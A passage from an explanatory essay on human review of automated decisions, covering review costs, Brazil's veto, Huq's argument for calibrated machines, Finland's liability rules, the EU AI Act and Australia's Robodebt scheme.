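| Original example | £333,000; 2,400 corrections | £190,000; 1,600 corrections | 37.5% |
| Only 10% of wrongly refused people contest | £333,000; 2,400 corrections | £142,000; 640 corrections | 37.5% |
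| Reviewers spend 15 minutes on every refusal and catch 60% of the wrong ones | £1,000,000; 4,800 corrections | £190,000; 1,600 corrections | 75% |
| 10% of rightly refused people contest | £333,000; 2,400 corrections | £448,000; 1,600 corrections | 37.5% |
| Only 1,000 of the 100,000 refusals are wrong | £333,000; 300 corrections | £129,000; 200 corrections | 37.5% |

Giving reviewers enough time can make reviewing every decision much more effective, but the lender pays for that time on every file. If the lender reviews only contested decisions, the biggest financial risk in the table is that many people with no case will ask for a review, which is another reason to explain refusals clearly.

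If the program improves, as in the last row, reviewing every decision costs the same in total, but each correction then costs £1,111, compared with £644 when people review only contested decisions. As the program improves, a single mistake has to be more harmful to justify reviewing every decision.

An organisation that says it reviews every decision at very low cost is probably not reviewing them. If reviewers spent only the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each claim, the lender could put all 100,000 refusals in front of them for about £1,300.

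### Costs outside the calculation

So far, the calculation assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct refusal. If reviewers who check every decision wrongly overturn 2% of the 92,000 correct refusals, they add 1,840 mistakes and reduce the net gain from 2,400 to 560. Reviewers of contested decisions might be more easily misled, because they hear from people who want a different answer. But even if they wrongly overturn 10% of the 2,760 correct refusals they see, they add only 276 mistakes, for a net gain of 1,324.

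Reviewing only contested decisions now does better than reviewing every decision, and the break-even contest rate falls from 37.5% to about 13%. This calculation treats wrongly granting a loan and wrongly refusing one as equally bad. A legislator may reasonably disagree, especially for decisions about food or housing.

The designs also impose different delays. If each file waits two days for a five-minute review, reviewing every decision delays all 100,000 people by two days. Reviewing only contested decisions gives everyone an answer in seconds, but the 1,600 people who win their challenges may have lived with a wrong refusal for a month. Correcting a decision before it takes effect is therefore often worth more than correcting it afterwards.

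The lender's budget doesn't include the applicants' time. If each of the 4,760 people who contest spends two hours finding documents and writing to the lender, they do 9,520 hours of unpaid work, more than the 8,333 hours the lender's staff would need to review every refusal.

Review can also discourage careless automation. In the example, all-decisions review adds £3.33 to the cost of each refusal, right or wrong. With contested-decisions review, a wrong refusal costs the lender an average of £10 in reviewers' time, because a quarter of those applicants ask for an hour-long review, while a correct refusal costs £1.20. Contested-decisions review therefore gives the lender a stronger reason to avoid mistakes, but also a reason to deter complaints, since each one prevented saves £40.

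Huq considers a related effect on governments. Machines make a power easier to use, so an agency that relies on them may use it more often. Requiring human involvement slows the agency down, and whether that is desirable depends on the power. His example is armed drones, where keeping a person involved might prevent a rapid increase in killing. Slower approval of housing benefit has no such advantage.

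### Brazil's veto and Britain's estimate

The Brazilian government used the cost argument to end a right to human review. Article 20 of the country's general data protection law, the LGPD, originally let people ask for a human to review a solely automated decision, so review was required only for contested decisions. Later in 2018, a provisional measure, which is a presidential decree with the force of law, removed the requirement that the reviewer be human.

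Congress restored the requirement when it turned the decree into permanent law. It added a paragraph that left the details to the data protection authority, which would have to consider the organisation's type and size or the volume of data it processed.

President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph on 8 July 2019. The official reason, given in Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), was that opening every solely automated decision to human review would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of start-ups. The government also expected the requirement to affect how lenders assess credit risk, reduce the supply of consumer credit and influence its price, with consequences for inflation and monetary policy. The central bank and the economy ministry were among the bodies that recommended the veto.

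The message contains no estimate of the cost. The vetoed paragraph would have required a lender to review a decision only when someone asked it to. In the worked example, that costs £1.90 per refusal, averaged over all refusals. A start-up with no reviewers might pay more, but the paragraph would have allowed the authority to make easier rules for small organisations. The argument about credit is more plausible, because a lender whose reviewers approve bad loans may charge other borrowers more. Without figures for how many people would contest refusals and how often reviewers would wrongly side with them, nobody can tell whether the effect would have been noticeable.

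Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso* reported that a coalition of civil society groups asked Congress to reverse at least three of the president's nine vetoes of the data protection legislation, including the one on automated decisions. The coalition thought the vetoes disregarded two years of debate between legislators, businesses and civil society. Congress rejected five of the vetoes, but on 2 October 2019 it upheld the one on automated decisions, according to Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019).

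As a result, Brazilians can still request a review, but the review may also be automated. If our loan applicant lived in Brazil, a second program could use the same outdated record and refuse her again. The lender could build a program that accepts her proof of repayment, but Article 20, as it stands after the veto, doesn't require this.

Congress could return to the question in its general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, which the Senate has passed. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies said the Chamber was still drafting its text and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The vote was then postponed until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). By 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada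 em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026), and on 5 November it was still in the Chamber (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported in June that the Chamber's science and technology committee had approved a separate consumer bill that includes a right to human review of automated decisions.

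When British ministers introduced their reform bill in October 2024, they expected the whole package to add about £10 billion to the economy over ten years. That total also covers digital identity services and a map of underground pipes and cables, so it doesn't show how much, if anything, the country gains from looser rules on automated decisions. Estimating that gain would require the same inputs as the worked example, including how many decisions organisations would newly automate and how many people would contest them.

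### Huq's case for a better machine

The Brazilian government objected mainly to the cost of human review. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq objects more broadly, doubting that adding a human usually improves the decision. He would give people an enforceable right to what he calls a well-calibrated machine decision. The paper deals with decisions by the state, such as those on welfare and bail, so its argument may not apply to banks and employers.

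Huq starts from the idea that nobody has a right to a correct result in every case. Even criminal courts, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt, accept that they will sometimes convict an innocent person. But people can demand a system that keeps mistakes acceptably rare. When both people and machines can make a prediction, he thinks machines will often make fewer mistakes overall.

Huq argues that adding a human can make such a system worse. His main example is sentencing in the US federal courts, where judges once had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Some studies also found larger racial disparities. He also cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate when they overrode a risk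 score.

The probation studies are the better evidence because they compare predictions with what people later did. Greater differences between judges show that sentencing is less consistent, but not which sentences were right, and Huq accepts that disparity alone doesn't prove a system is flawed.

#### His objection to review on request

Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Her case seems to justify human review for people who have been refused, since she had information that the automated check lacked.

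Huq replies that people with weak cases will ask for review too. He calls them the Elizabeth Taylors. Wealth, education and social class are likely to be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell strong cases from weak ones. Each undeserved win also harms someone else. A housing agency may give away a place that another family needed, and a judge may release someone who goes on to commit a violent crime. Huq is sceptical even of a narrower right for people whose scores are close to the cut-off.

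The worked example allows for this problem, and reviewing only contested decisions still produced a net gain. That gain would disappear if reviewers overturned more than 58% of the 2,760 correct refusals. Huq's argument is a good reason to measure these mistakes, but it can't establish in advance that they outnumber the corrections.

He also argues that new information is often irrelevant, because many laws list exactly which facts count. If a benefit depends only on income and household size, a reviewer can't consider the claimant's personal story. But this argument doesn't address our loan applicant's complaint, which is that the bank got a relevant fact wrong. Huq himself recognises that faulty records can cause mistakes in an otherwise accurate system.

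His third argument is more persuasive. If a program regularly gets a certain kind of case wrong, the organisation should fix the data or the program, because correcting individual complaints leaves the fault in place. If the lender in the example could halve its wrong refusals from 8,000 to 4,000, that would prevent more mistakes than either form of review corrects, and it would help people who never complain. If this cost less than £333,000 a year, it would be a better use of the money than checking every refusal.

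But the lender could do both. With 4,000 wrong refusals left, reviewing contested decisions at the same rates would correct another 800 for about £150,000. Huq himself accepts that individual reviews may help find systemic problems alongside audits.

#### What the right would contain

Under Huq's most basic definition, a tool is well calibrated if it doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common industry performance standards. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality. Experts could examine the tool's source code and test how it behaves in use. In statistics, "calibrated" has a narrower meaning. For example, about 10% of the people a tool rates at a 10% risk of default should default.

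Huq calls the proposal tentative and leaves its details to later work. Its reference to industry standards is weak, because a poor tool can meet them if the whole industry performs badly. Individuals would also struggle to enforce it. A refused applicant can say that she repaid a debt, but she would need data on thousands of other people to show that a program was badly calibrated. Regulators or organisations with such data would probably have to bring most of the cases.

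Huq also accepts that machines are unsuitable for decisions where there is too little past data or nothing measurable to predict, as critics say of programs that rate teachers, and for decisions that involve an ethical judgement.

The law professor Cary Coglianese supports Huq in The Regulatory Review. He argues that machines should be compared with the flawed people who would otherwise decide, including overloaded officials who treat people coldly or leave them waiting for years. He makes exceptions for unique circumstances and fundamental value choices. He expects that people may in time stop demanding human decisions and claim a right to machine ones.

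Coglianese cites eBay's automated system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers as evidence that people can prefer automation. Customers who use it are apparently more likely to return to eBay than customers who never have a dispute. This shows that people can be content without a human, at least in disputes over a purchase. It is weaker evidence about someone who has lost a benefit and has no other welfare office to go to.

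### Dignity, individual circumstances and legitimacy

Some people defend human review even where it doesn't reduce mistakes. One reason is dignity, which was among Bygrave's concerns about being judged by a machine. Huq replies that a human decision can be humiliating too. An official may rush through the case or take a dislike to the person, who may also have to discuss their failings with a powerful stranger. Huq thinks welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might find a machine easier to deal with.

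If people differ on this, the dignity argument supports giving them a choice. It gives little support to a five-minute check of every file, because our applicant would never meet the loan officer or have a say, and someone who valued privacy couldn't refuse the check. Reviewing only contested decisions comes closer to offering that choice, because people can ask to speak to a human, though only after the automated decision.

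Another defence is that people should be judged on their individual circumstances, not on what similar people have done. Huq points out that a program can use facts about the individual and that human judgement also relies on generalisations. He sees no general objection to basing predictions on evidence about groups.

He is less certain about decisions on what someone has already done. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Martin Smith, a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, relies on those odds to conclude that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both have reason to bet on blue, but only the friend's belief depends on what the screen is showing.

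A driver is in a similar position when a platform closes their account because their trips resemble those of known fraudsters. The pattern may make fraud likely without showing that this driver committed it. Huq plays down this problem because he thinks governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions, and because he ties the problem mainly to deterrence, which is the state's concern. But the driver also has an interest in not being blamed on probability alone. This is a good reason to have a human look for direct evidence before an accusation takes effect, and it applies to dismissal for misconduct as well as to fraud.

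Individual circumstances matter even when they are rare. Huq would add the missing factor to the program, and this works for common circumstances. But if a circumstance affects one applicant in 10,000, the designers may not have thought of it, and there will be few examples to train the program on. Staff at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline did better than a faulty score partly because they had information that the score did not include.

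The third defence is legitimacy. The legal scholar T.R.S. Allan argues that the law's moral claim to a citizen's allegiance depends on treating that citizen as an equal who can take part in the process. Huq admits he may not have a complete response, but he doesn't find the argument compelling as a general rule. A more practical argument, from research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, is that people who feel an official has heard them are more likely to obey the law afterwards. Huq notes that other researchers have recently challenged this evidence.

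Allan's argument applies mainly to the state, since a bank doesn't ask its customers for allegiance. It also requires that the person be heard, so an official who silently approves an automated refusal does nothing for legitimacy in this sense, even if the official's name is on the letter. A hearing after the refusal does more, provided the person knows about it and the reviewer can change the result.

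## Naming a person who answers for the decision

An official who silently approves an automated refusal may still serve one purpose by being answerable for it. This is why many people who accept that reviewers miss mistakes still want a human in the process.

### The liability argument

A program can't answer for a decision, because a court can't usefully fine it, an employer can't discipline it, and a rejected applicant can't question it about its reasons. *Liability for AI Decision-Making* (Giuffrida, 2019) discusses making AI systems legal persons, as corporations are. But a successful claimant has to be paid, so the system would have to own assets or somebody would have to pay on its behalf. Either way, people or companies would ultimately provide the money.

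It can also be unclear which of the people involved is responsible. Those who may share responsibility, according to Giuffrida, include developers, people who train the algorithm, people who collect and process the data, owners of the software and its final users. In our loan case, a credit agency may have supplied the outdated debt record, a software firm wrote the program, the bank's data team set the cut-off, and the lending department decided to use the program, so each can blame the others.

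If the bank names a human, the applicant has someone to question or complain about, even if the software firm and the data team blame each other. The named person also has a reason to check the file, because a careless mistake may get them reprimanded or fired. Older research on automation bias provides some evidence for this effect.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that nobody would otherwise be responsible. The bank refused the loan, and the applicant can complain about the bank or sue it if the refusal was unlawful. If several organisations are responsible for damage from the same unlawful use of her data, Article 82 of the GDPR lets her claim full compensation from any one of them, and they have to settle the shares among themselves. The main argument for naming someone is that the bank could otherwise pay her without any individual having to explain the mistake or prevent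 the next one.

### Who stands behind a decision in each design

Under all-decisions review, a human is involved in every decision, but the applicant may not know who it is. Lazcoz and de Hert note that the GDPR gives people no right to learn about or reach the human whose involvement keeps a decision from being solely automated. A loan officer may answer to the bank for refusing a loan without ever having to answer to the applicant.

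When people review only contested decisions, no one answers for the rest. In the worked example, 100,000 refusals led to 4,760 requests for review. The reviewers can answer for how they handled those, but no one has looked at the other 95,240, which include 6,000 of the 8,000 wrong refusals. Even in a contested case, the reviewer didn't make the original mistake and can answer only for failing to correct it.

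Somebody approved the program, though, and the bank could make that person answerable for all 100,000 refusals. The liability argument therefore supports naming a human for every decision, but that human doesn't have to read every file.

### Lazcoz and de Hert's version

Lazcoz and de Hert see human involvement mainly as a way for the controller to meet its own duty under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, and less as a way to give the applicant someone to blame. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following the data protection principles, which include fairness and accuracy, and requires it to be able to show that it does. A bank has given up responsibility for its own decisions if it lets a program refuse people and no employee can tell whether the refusals are accurate.

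The bank must then be able to show what its reviewers contribute. Lazcoz and de Hert propose doing this in a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks and safeguards that Article 35 requires for this kind of decision-making. The assessment should record how much humans are involved and at what stage. A bank that adds a loan officer must still carry out the assessment, because Article 35 also covers partly automated decisions.

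Nobody can tell from one file whether an officer defers to the machine, since an officer who agrees with a score may have thought hard about it. Lazcoz and de Hert therefore want controllers to look at patterns across many decisions and at the incentives reviewers face. If the officers contribute nothing, the bank should try another division of labour, such as having the program estimate the risk while officers look for unusual circumstances. If no arrangement works, the bank is taking solely automated decisions and needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

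The evidence that reviewers often fail is less damaging to this version of the argument, which requires the controller to find those failures and act on them. Its weakness is that controllers mostly assess themselves, as Lazcoz and de Hert concede. The GDPR doesn't require controllers to publish these assessments, so a refused applicant will rarely see them.

### Finland's 2023 law

Finland had to solve this problem for its public authorities because its constitution makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Under section 118, anyone harmed by an unlawful official act can seek the official's punishment and damages. *Virkavastuu julkishallinnon muuttuvassa toimintaympäristössä* (Mäntylä, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Finnish government, describes this liability as an important control on the use of public power.

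No official personally makes an automated decision. The Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, raised this problem when the government wanted to let the immigration service automate some decisions. It gave a critical opinion in 2018 and another on a revised bill, Perustuslakivaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2019 vp* (2019). According to *Automaattiseen päätöksentekoon liittyvät yleislainsäädännön sääntelytarpeet* (2020), a preliminary study for new legislation, the committee saw difficulties for both good administration and officials' liability.

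Taxpayers had complained about incorrect tax decisions. A deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax authority was deciding cases fully automatically without a precise enough basis in law (Hirvonen, 2022, *Regulating Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*).

#### Who answers for what

Parliament's solution was to attach liability to the system instead of the individual decision. Siivonen explains the reasoning: an official can't influence the outcome of a particular automated decision and so can't be liable for its lawfulness, but officials do introduce and maintain the system. The rules are in Finlex's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), which took effect on 1 May 2023. An authority has to identify:

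- the person who checks that the program's written rules are lawful and approves them;
- a person responsible for quality assurance, which includes making sure that the program matches those rules before launch and whenever the authority changes it;
- a person responsible for monitoring the decisions and dealing with errors once the program is in use;
- the maker of the deployment decision, the formal decision to start using the program, which the authority must publish on its website.

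Public employees who aren't civil servants have the same criminal liability for these tasks, except that a court can't remove them from office.

Suppose a benefit program rejects claims because it applies last year's income limit. If the written rules contained the old limit, the person who approved them has to answer for the mistake. If the rules were right but the program didn't follow them, the person responsible for quality assurance has to answer for it. If the authority learned of the mistake in March but was still sending wrong refusals in June, the person responsible for handling errors has to explain why. Each of them answers for every affected claim, including those that nobody contested.

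This arrangement works partly because Finland limits what authorities may automate. The program must apply rules that people wrote in advance, which someone can read and compare with the statute. An authority also can't automate a decision that needs case-by-case judgement unless an official has already made that judgement. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, therefore uses no learning AI for automated decisions. If our bank's program learned from past loans how to weigh each factor, there may be no human-written rules to approve. A designated person could still answer for the choice of data, the tests and the error rate the bank accepted, but it would be harder to say what counts as a failure.

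#### How a person gets a human correction

Under the general procedure in Finlex's *Administrative law* (2003), as amended in 2023, an automated decision must state that a program made it and where the recipient can find the deployment decision. Unlike an ordinary Finnish decision, it doesn't have to name someone who can give more information. A claimant may therefore get less help than before in finding out whom to ask about her refusal, even though the authority has named several people internally.

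She has 30 days from notification to request a correction in writing, free of charge, and must say what she wants changed and why. A human must decide the request, and the authority must handle it urgently and give reasons. If it turns her down, she can generally go to an administrative court. The authority does not have to offer this procedure if the program granted everything she asked for and nobody else is affected. A separate law on tax and customs lets authorities automate some correction requests.

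In Finland, a person reviews an individual decision when someone contests it, and designated people answer for the system as a whole. Authorities can also check cases without waiting for a complaint. Finnish Customs takes some cases, partly at random, out of automated processing and handles them manually to check quality. An authority that discovers a mistake can start correcting a decision on its own initiative for up to five years.

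#### Where the arrangement may fail

Hirvonen asks whether a person or a legal entity should be accountable. Finnish officials are criminally liable as individuals, but a fault may result from several people's reasonable choices or from wrong data in another authority's register. In such cases, good documentation may show who did what without showing that anyone committed an offence. The claimant can still have the decision corrected, and the authority may owe her damages.

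The rules also don't cover programs that only assist officials. At PRH, the patent and registration office, a system drafts some decisions and an officer makes the final decision. The agency doesn't count this as automated decision-making, and the officer is responsible for the decision as for any other. If officers routinely approved drafts without checking them, they could be liable for the faults of a system that nobody had been designated to answer for.

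### When the named person has no control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the human closest to a failure can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had cut back the emergency cooling. But a light on the control panel had led them to believe that a stuck-open valve was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve.

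A loan officer who has five minutes for each file could end up in a similar position. The bank chose the program, the data and the pace of work, but the officer's name is on the refusal. If the applicant complains, the bank can discipline the officer and change nothing else. Detroit's police chief similarly blamed the investigators for a wrongful arrest.

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are fully automatic except that a human rubber-stamps the results. His examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and content moderation on social media. Wagner argues that the law tends to treat a decision as either a human's or a machine's. Once a human has signed off, the safeguards for automated decisions may no longer apply, and the human may be liable for a result they could hardly influence.

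The GDPR's test of meaningful involvement should prevent this, but only if someone checks how far the person who signed was involved in the decision, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in Uber's case.

#### Why organisations may want a nominal human

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) shows that the law already influences whether organisations keep a person in an automated process. Liability rules can encourage or discourage this. In American medicine, a manufacturer that has properly warned the doctor generally doesn't have to warn the patient. A company that sells diagnostic software therefore has a reason to keep a doctor between its program and the patient, even if the doctor can't spot the program's mistakes.

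Giuffrida points out, however, that the European requirement of human review may put one more person, or that person's employer, at risk of liability. An organisation that worries about this will prefer to leave the human out wherever the law permits.

Crootof and colleagues criticise legislators who respond to a machine's weaknesses by adding a human, as if the pair would automatically combine the strengths of both. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They take no side on whether humans or machines should decide, but they want legislators to say what the human is there to do, and then to regulate the whole system, including its technical design and the organisation around it.

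People who oversee automated decisions can have several roles, including correcting errors, slowing a process down, protecting dignity and being accountable. One person may not be able to fill all of these. A reviewer who corrects errors needs the file and enough time to read it. Someone who answers for a program's error rate may never see a file, but needs the power to switch the program off.

### Putting the liability on the organisation

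These objections are good reasons not to make the reviewer personally liable for wrong outcomes. They are weaker against making the organisation liable for the decision and the reviewer answerable only for reviewing it properly.

Personal liability for outcomes could make the review worse. A loan officer who wrongly follows the program can blame it, but one who wrongly overrides it has nobody else to blame. Officers who fear for their jobs will tend to follow the program, especially when it recommends refusal, because a bad loan appears in the bank's accounts and a wrongly refused one usually doesn't. If the bank has to compensate people for wrong refusals, it has a financial reason to look for those mistakes too. The bank can also correct the data, hire more reviewers or replace the program, which the officer can't do.

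Regulators already act against organisations on this basis. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the food delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms it used to manage its riders. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, the company's breaches included lacking the safeguards that Article 22(3) requires for automated decisions based on a contract.

A fine may be smaller than the savings from automation, and a company can pay it without any manager having to explain the failure. British financial regulation therefore holds individual managers responsible. Banks must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager if the bank breaks the rules in that manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. This liability falls on someone who can change the system, so it is less likely to create a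 moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control over the system takes the blame for its failures.

The reviewer needs the authority and time to disagree with the program, and protection from punishment for an honest override. EU law on platform work already provides that protection. A reviewer who has all of this and signs without reading should still answer for it. If the reports about Cigna are accurate, both its doctors and their managers have something to explain.

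### What EU law requires of deployers and manufacturers

The European Union's AI Act also places the main duty on the organisation that uses the AI system, which it calls the deployer. In our example, this is the bank. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The draft that Lazcoz and de Hert examined mentioned competence and authority only in a recital, but the final act made them binding requirements. Article 14 requires the system's provider to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

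The act doesn't generally require overseers to examine every decision. A bank could assign a team to watch error rates across all applications and suspend the program if they rise. The act also doesn't make the overseers personally liable or require the bank to tell applicants who they are. If the bank neglects its duties under Article 26, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

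These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), an amending regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by product safety law. Until then, a bank's duty to involve competent people comes mainly from the GDPR. Even after the duties apply, many of Finland's automated administrative decisions will probably stay outside the act, because its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people.

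The loan applicant might also want to sue the firm that wrote the program. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defect even if they weren't careless. If a product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the damage.

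But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. Financial loss on its own doesn't count, and neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy. The applicant therefore couldn't use it to recover the extra cost of borrowing elsewhere. A patient whose health suffered because defective software led an insurer to refuse treatment might have a claim against the software's manufacturer, but the insurer wouldn't become liable under the directive just by using the software.

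The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025. For most wrong decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, people still have to bring a claim against the organisation that made the decision, under data protection, discrimination, contract or administrative law.

### What a designation must state

An organisation that names a designated decision-maker without defining the role may simply be choosing in advance whom to blame. Wagner's criteria for real human agency include time, qualifications, support, access to information and authority. Taken together with the Finnish rules, they suggest that a written designation should state:

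- which decisions and which version of the program it covers, and from what date;
- whether the person answers for approving the program, monitoring its errors or deciding individual cases;
- what the person can do without asking permission, such as change a decision, suspend the program or demand corrected data;
- what training, information and time the organisation will provide, including a limit on a reviewer's caseload;
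- which failures can lead to discipline or personal liability, and which the organisation alone must answer for;
- who takes over when the person is away or leaves the job;
- how someone affected by a decision can reach the person or their office;
- what records the organisation keeps, and for how long.

Finland requires authorities to be able to show, for at least five years after a decision, which rules the program applied and at what stages a human took part. Without such records, a new head of department could be unable to find out why the program refused someone three years ago.

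Our bank would need to name at least two people. The head of lending could answer for the program and all its refusals, and have the power to suspend it. A reviewer would answer for handling contested refusals properly. The bank could publish the head of lending's name and give applicants an office to contact for reviews, so that the public doesn't associate the program with a junior employee who didn't choose it.

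## People who cannot see or challenge the decision

Publishing the address of a review office helps only the applicants who have a reason to write to it. An applicant who contests a refusal has already got through five steps:

- She learned that a program made the decision.
- She understood enough about the decision to notice the mistake.
- She found out where to complain.
- She complained before the deadline.
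- She accepted the effort of complaining and the risk of upsetting an organisation she may depend on.

If she fails at any of the five steps, the refusal stands, so modest difficulties at each step can have a large combined effect. If 80% of the wrongly refused applicants who reach each step get through it, about 33% get through all five. If the rate is 53% at each step, only about 4% get through all five.

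Opacity means the affected person cannot find out that a machine made the decision, or why. This makes mistakes harder for everyone to notice, including lawyers. Digital exclusion makes all five steps harder for people who lack the access, skills, confidence or support to use online services.

### When nobody can find out what the program did

In December 2023 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, held a meeting of lawyers and campaigners who work on automated decisions. Many had clients who had received unfair decisions but couldn't learn what part automation had played, as Leslie reported in *AI and automation* (2024). Freedom of information requests often didn't help, because public authorities relied on exemptions, especially the one for law enforcement, without properly considering whether disclosure would cause harm.

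Clients who did find out about the program were often unwilling to go to court. Litigation is slow and demanding, and people who depend on a welfare or immigration authority hesitate to sue it. Many who threatened legal action had their own problem solved before a court heard the case, so the authority could go on using a possibly unlawful system on everyone else. These accounts come from people who advise claimants, so they are better evidence of how challenges fail than of how often they fail.

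A refused loan applicant knows that the bank turned her down, but someone whom a program selects for a fraud investigation may not know about it. According to *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* (Popescu Ljungholm, 2026), the Dutch authorities never told people that SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, had assessed them. A complaints procedure, however good, would not have helped these people.

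### Who has trouble with online services

The Civil Justice Council's *Report on Digital Disadvantage* (2025) examined the problem for the courts of England and Wales. It found no agreed definition of digital exclusion, and eight official trackers that measure different aspects of it with different data. There is therefore no single current figure for how many people it affects, and the figures the Council cites are a few years old:

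- About 6% of British households had no internet access at home in 2021.
- In 2022–23, a million people cut back or cancelled their broadband packages, according to the charity Citizens Advice.
- Around 2.4 million adults could not carry out basic tasks such as connecting to Wi-Fi or updating a password, according to a House of Lords committee in 2023.

Many people with an internet connection would still struggle with a bank's online complaint form, so counting households without a connection misses them. *Connected but still excluded* (Ranchordás, 2022) distinguishes a lack of access from a lack of the skills to use it. Some people read poorly or don't know the official language well, and others have no time to learn how a government website works. A bereavement can leave a normally capable person unable to cope with online forms. Young people can be excluded too, so a bank can't identify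 these customers by age alone.

Ranchordás argues that digital inequality denies vulnerable people their rights in two ways. A program may score them worse because of their ethnicity or poverty, for instance by rating them as more likely to commit welfare fraud, and they are also less able to deal with the online system that produced the score. If this is right, the people who contest the fewest decisions may also be subject to the most mistakes.

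People who are good with computers may also fail to challenge a decision. Participants at a 2024 Civil Justice Council forum pointed out that many people don't realise they have a legal problem until it is too late. An experienced programmer may assume that a bank's refusal is final and never look for the complaint form.

Online notices also make it easier to miss a deadline. Dutch authorities notify people of some decisions only through a government portal, and people who overlook the email alert can lose their chance to object. The country's highest administrative court used to be strict about late objections, but in 2020 it accepted that special circumstances could excuse them. This probably helps few of the people who missed the email, since they must be willing to argue about their lateness in court.

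The form for contesting a decision can itself stop people from contesting it. Transformative Private Law, an academic blog, lists compulsory electronic identification, strict file formats and pages that time out as common obstacles. It also describes the EU's online platform for settling consumer disputes, which had millions of visits a year, although fewer than 2% of complaints led to any real engagement by the trader. This shows that heavy traffic on a complaints page is poor evidence that complaints work. The figure doesn't measure digital exclusion, because traders had little reason to take part.

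### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, the Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of Australians of owing the welfare agency money. It used simple data matching, with no machine learning. The agency calculated many of the supposed overpayments just by averaging people's income over the year, according to Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site.

#### How averaging created a debt

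Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program spread a person's income for the year evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the agency inferred that the person had under-reported, invited them to prove otherwise, and demanded repayment if they didn't.

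Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits and reports no income. Her employer's tax record gives the whole year as her period of employment. The program divides her income by 26 and assumes that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when she was out of work. She now appears to have hidden A$13,000, although her reports and the total in the tax record were both correct.

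A Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, found in 2023 that this method did not comply with social security law and that its results were often inaccurate. The agency could have known about the inaccuracy from its own pilot, which indicated that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably wrong because they relied on averaging. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes this finding.

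#### Recipients had to disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, the agency also matched tax and benefit data, but its officers then examined the file, spoke to the recipient, and used their legal powers to get information from employers. They reviewed around 20,000 files for each year. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government later added more years. To make the expected savings, the agency wanted most cases to be handled online with as little staff involvement as possible.

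Recipients therefore had to do the work that officers had previously done. They had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, though nobody had told them at the time to keep their payslips. The agency could have asked the employers itself. If recipients didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, the program applied the average and raised a debt. They faced a 10% penalty as well.

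It was difficult to reply to the agency's letters, which for some periods gave no telephone number and did not explain the debt, according to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Staff directed people to the website, and those who came to an office often couldn't settle the matter there. If people didn't reply, the agency deducted money from current recipients' benefits, and it could send debt collectors after former recipients or take their tax refunds. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the agency claimed they owed it money.

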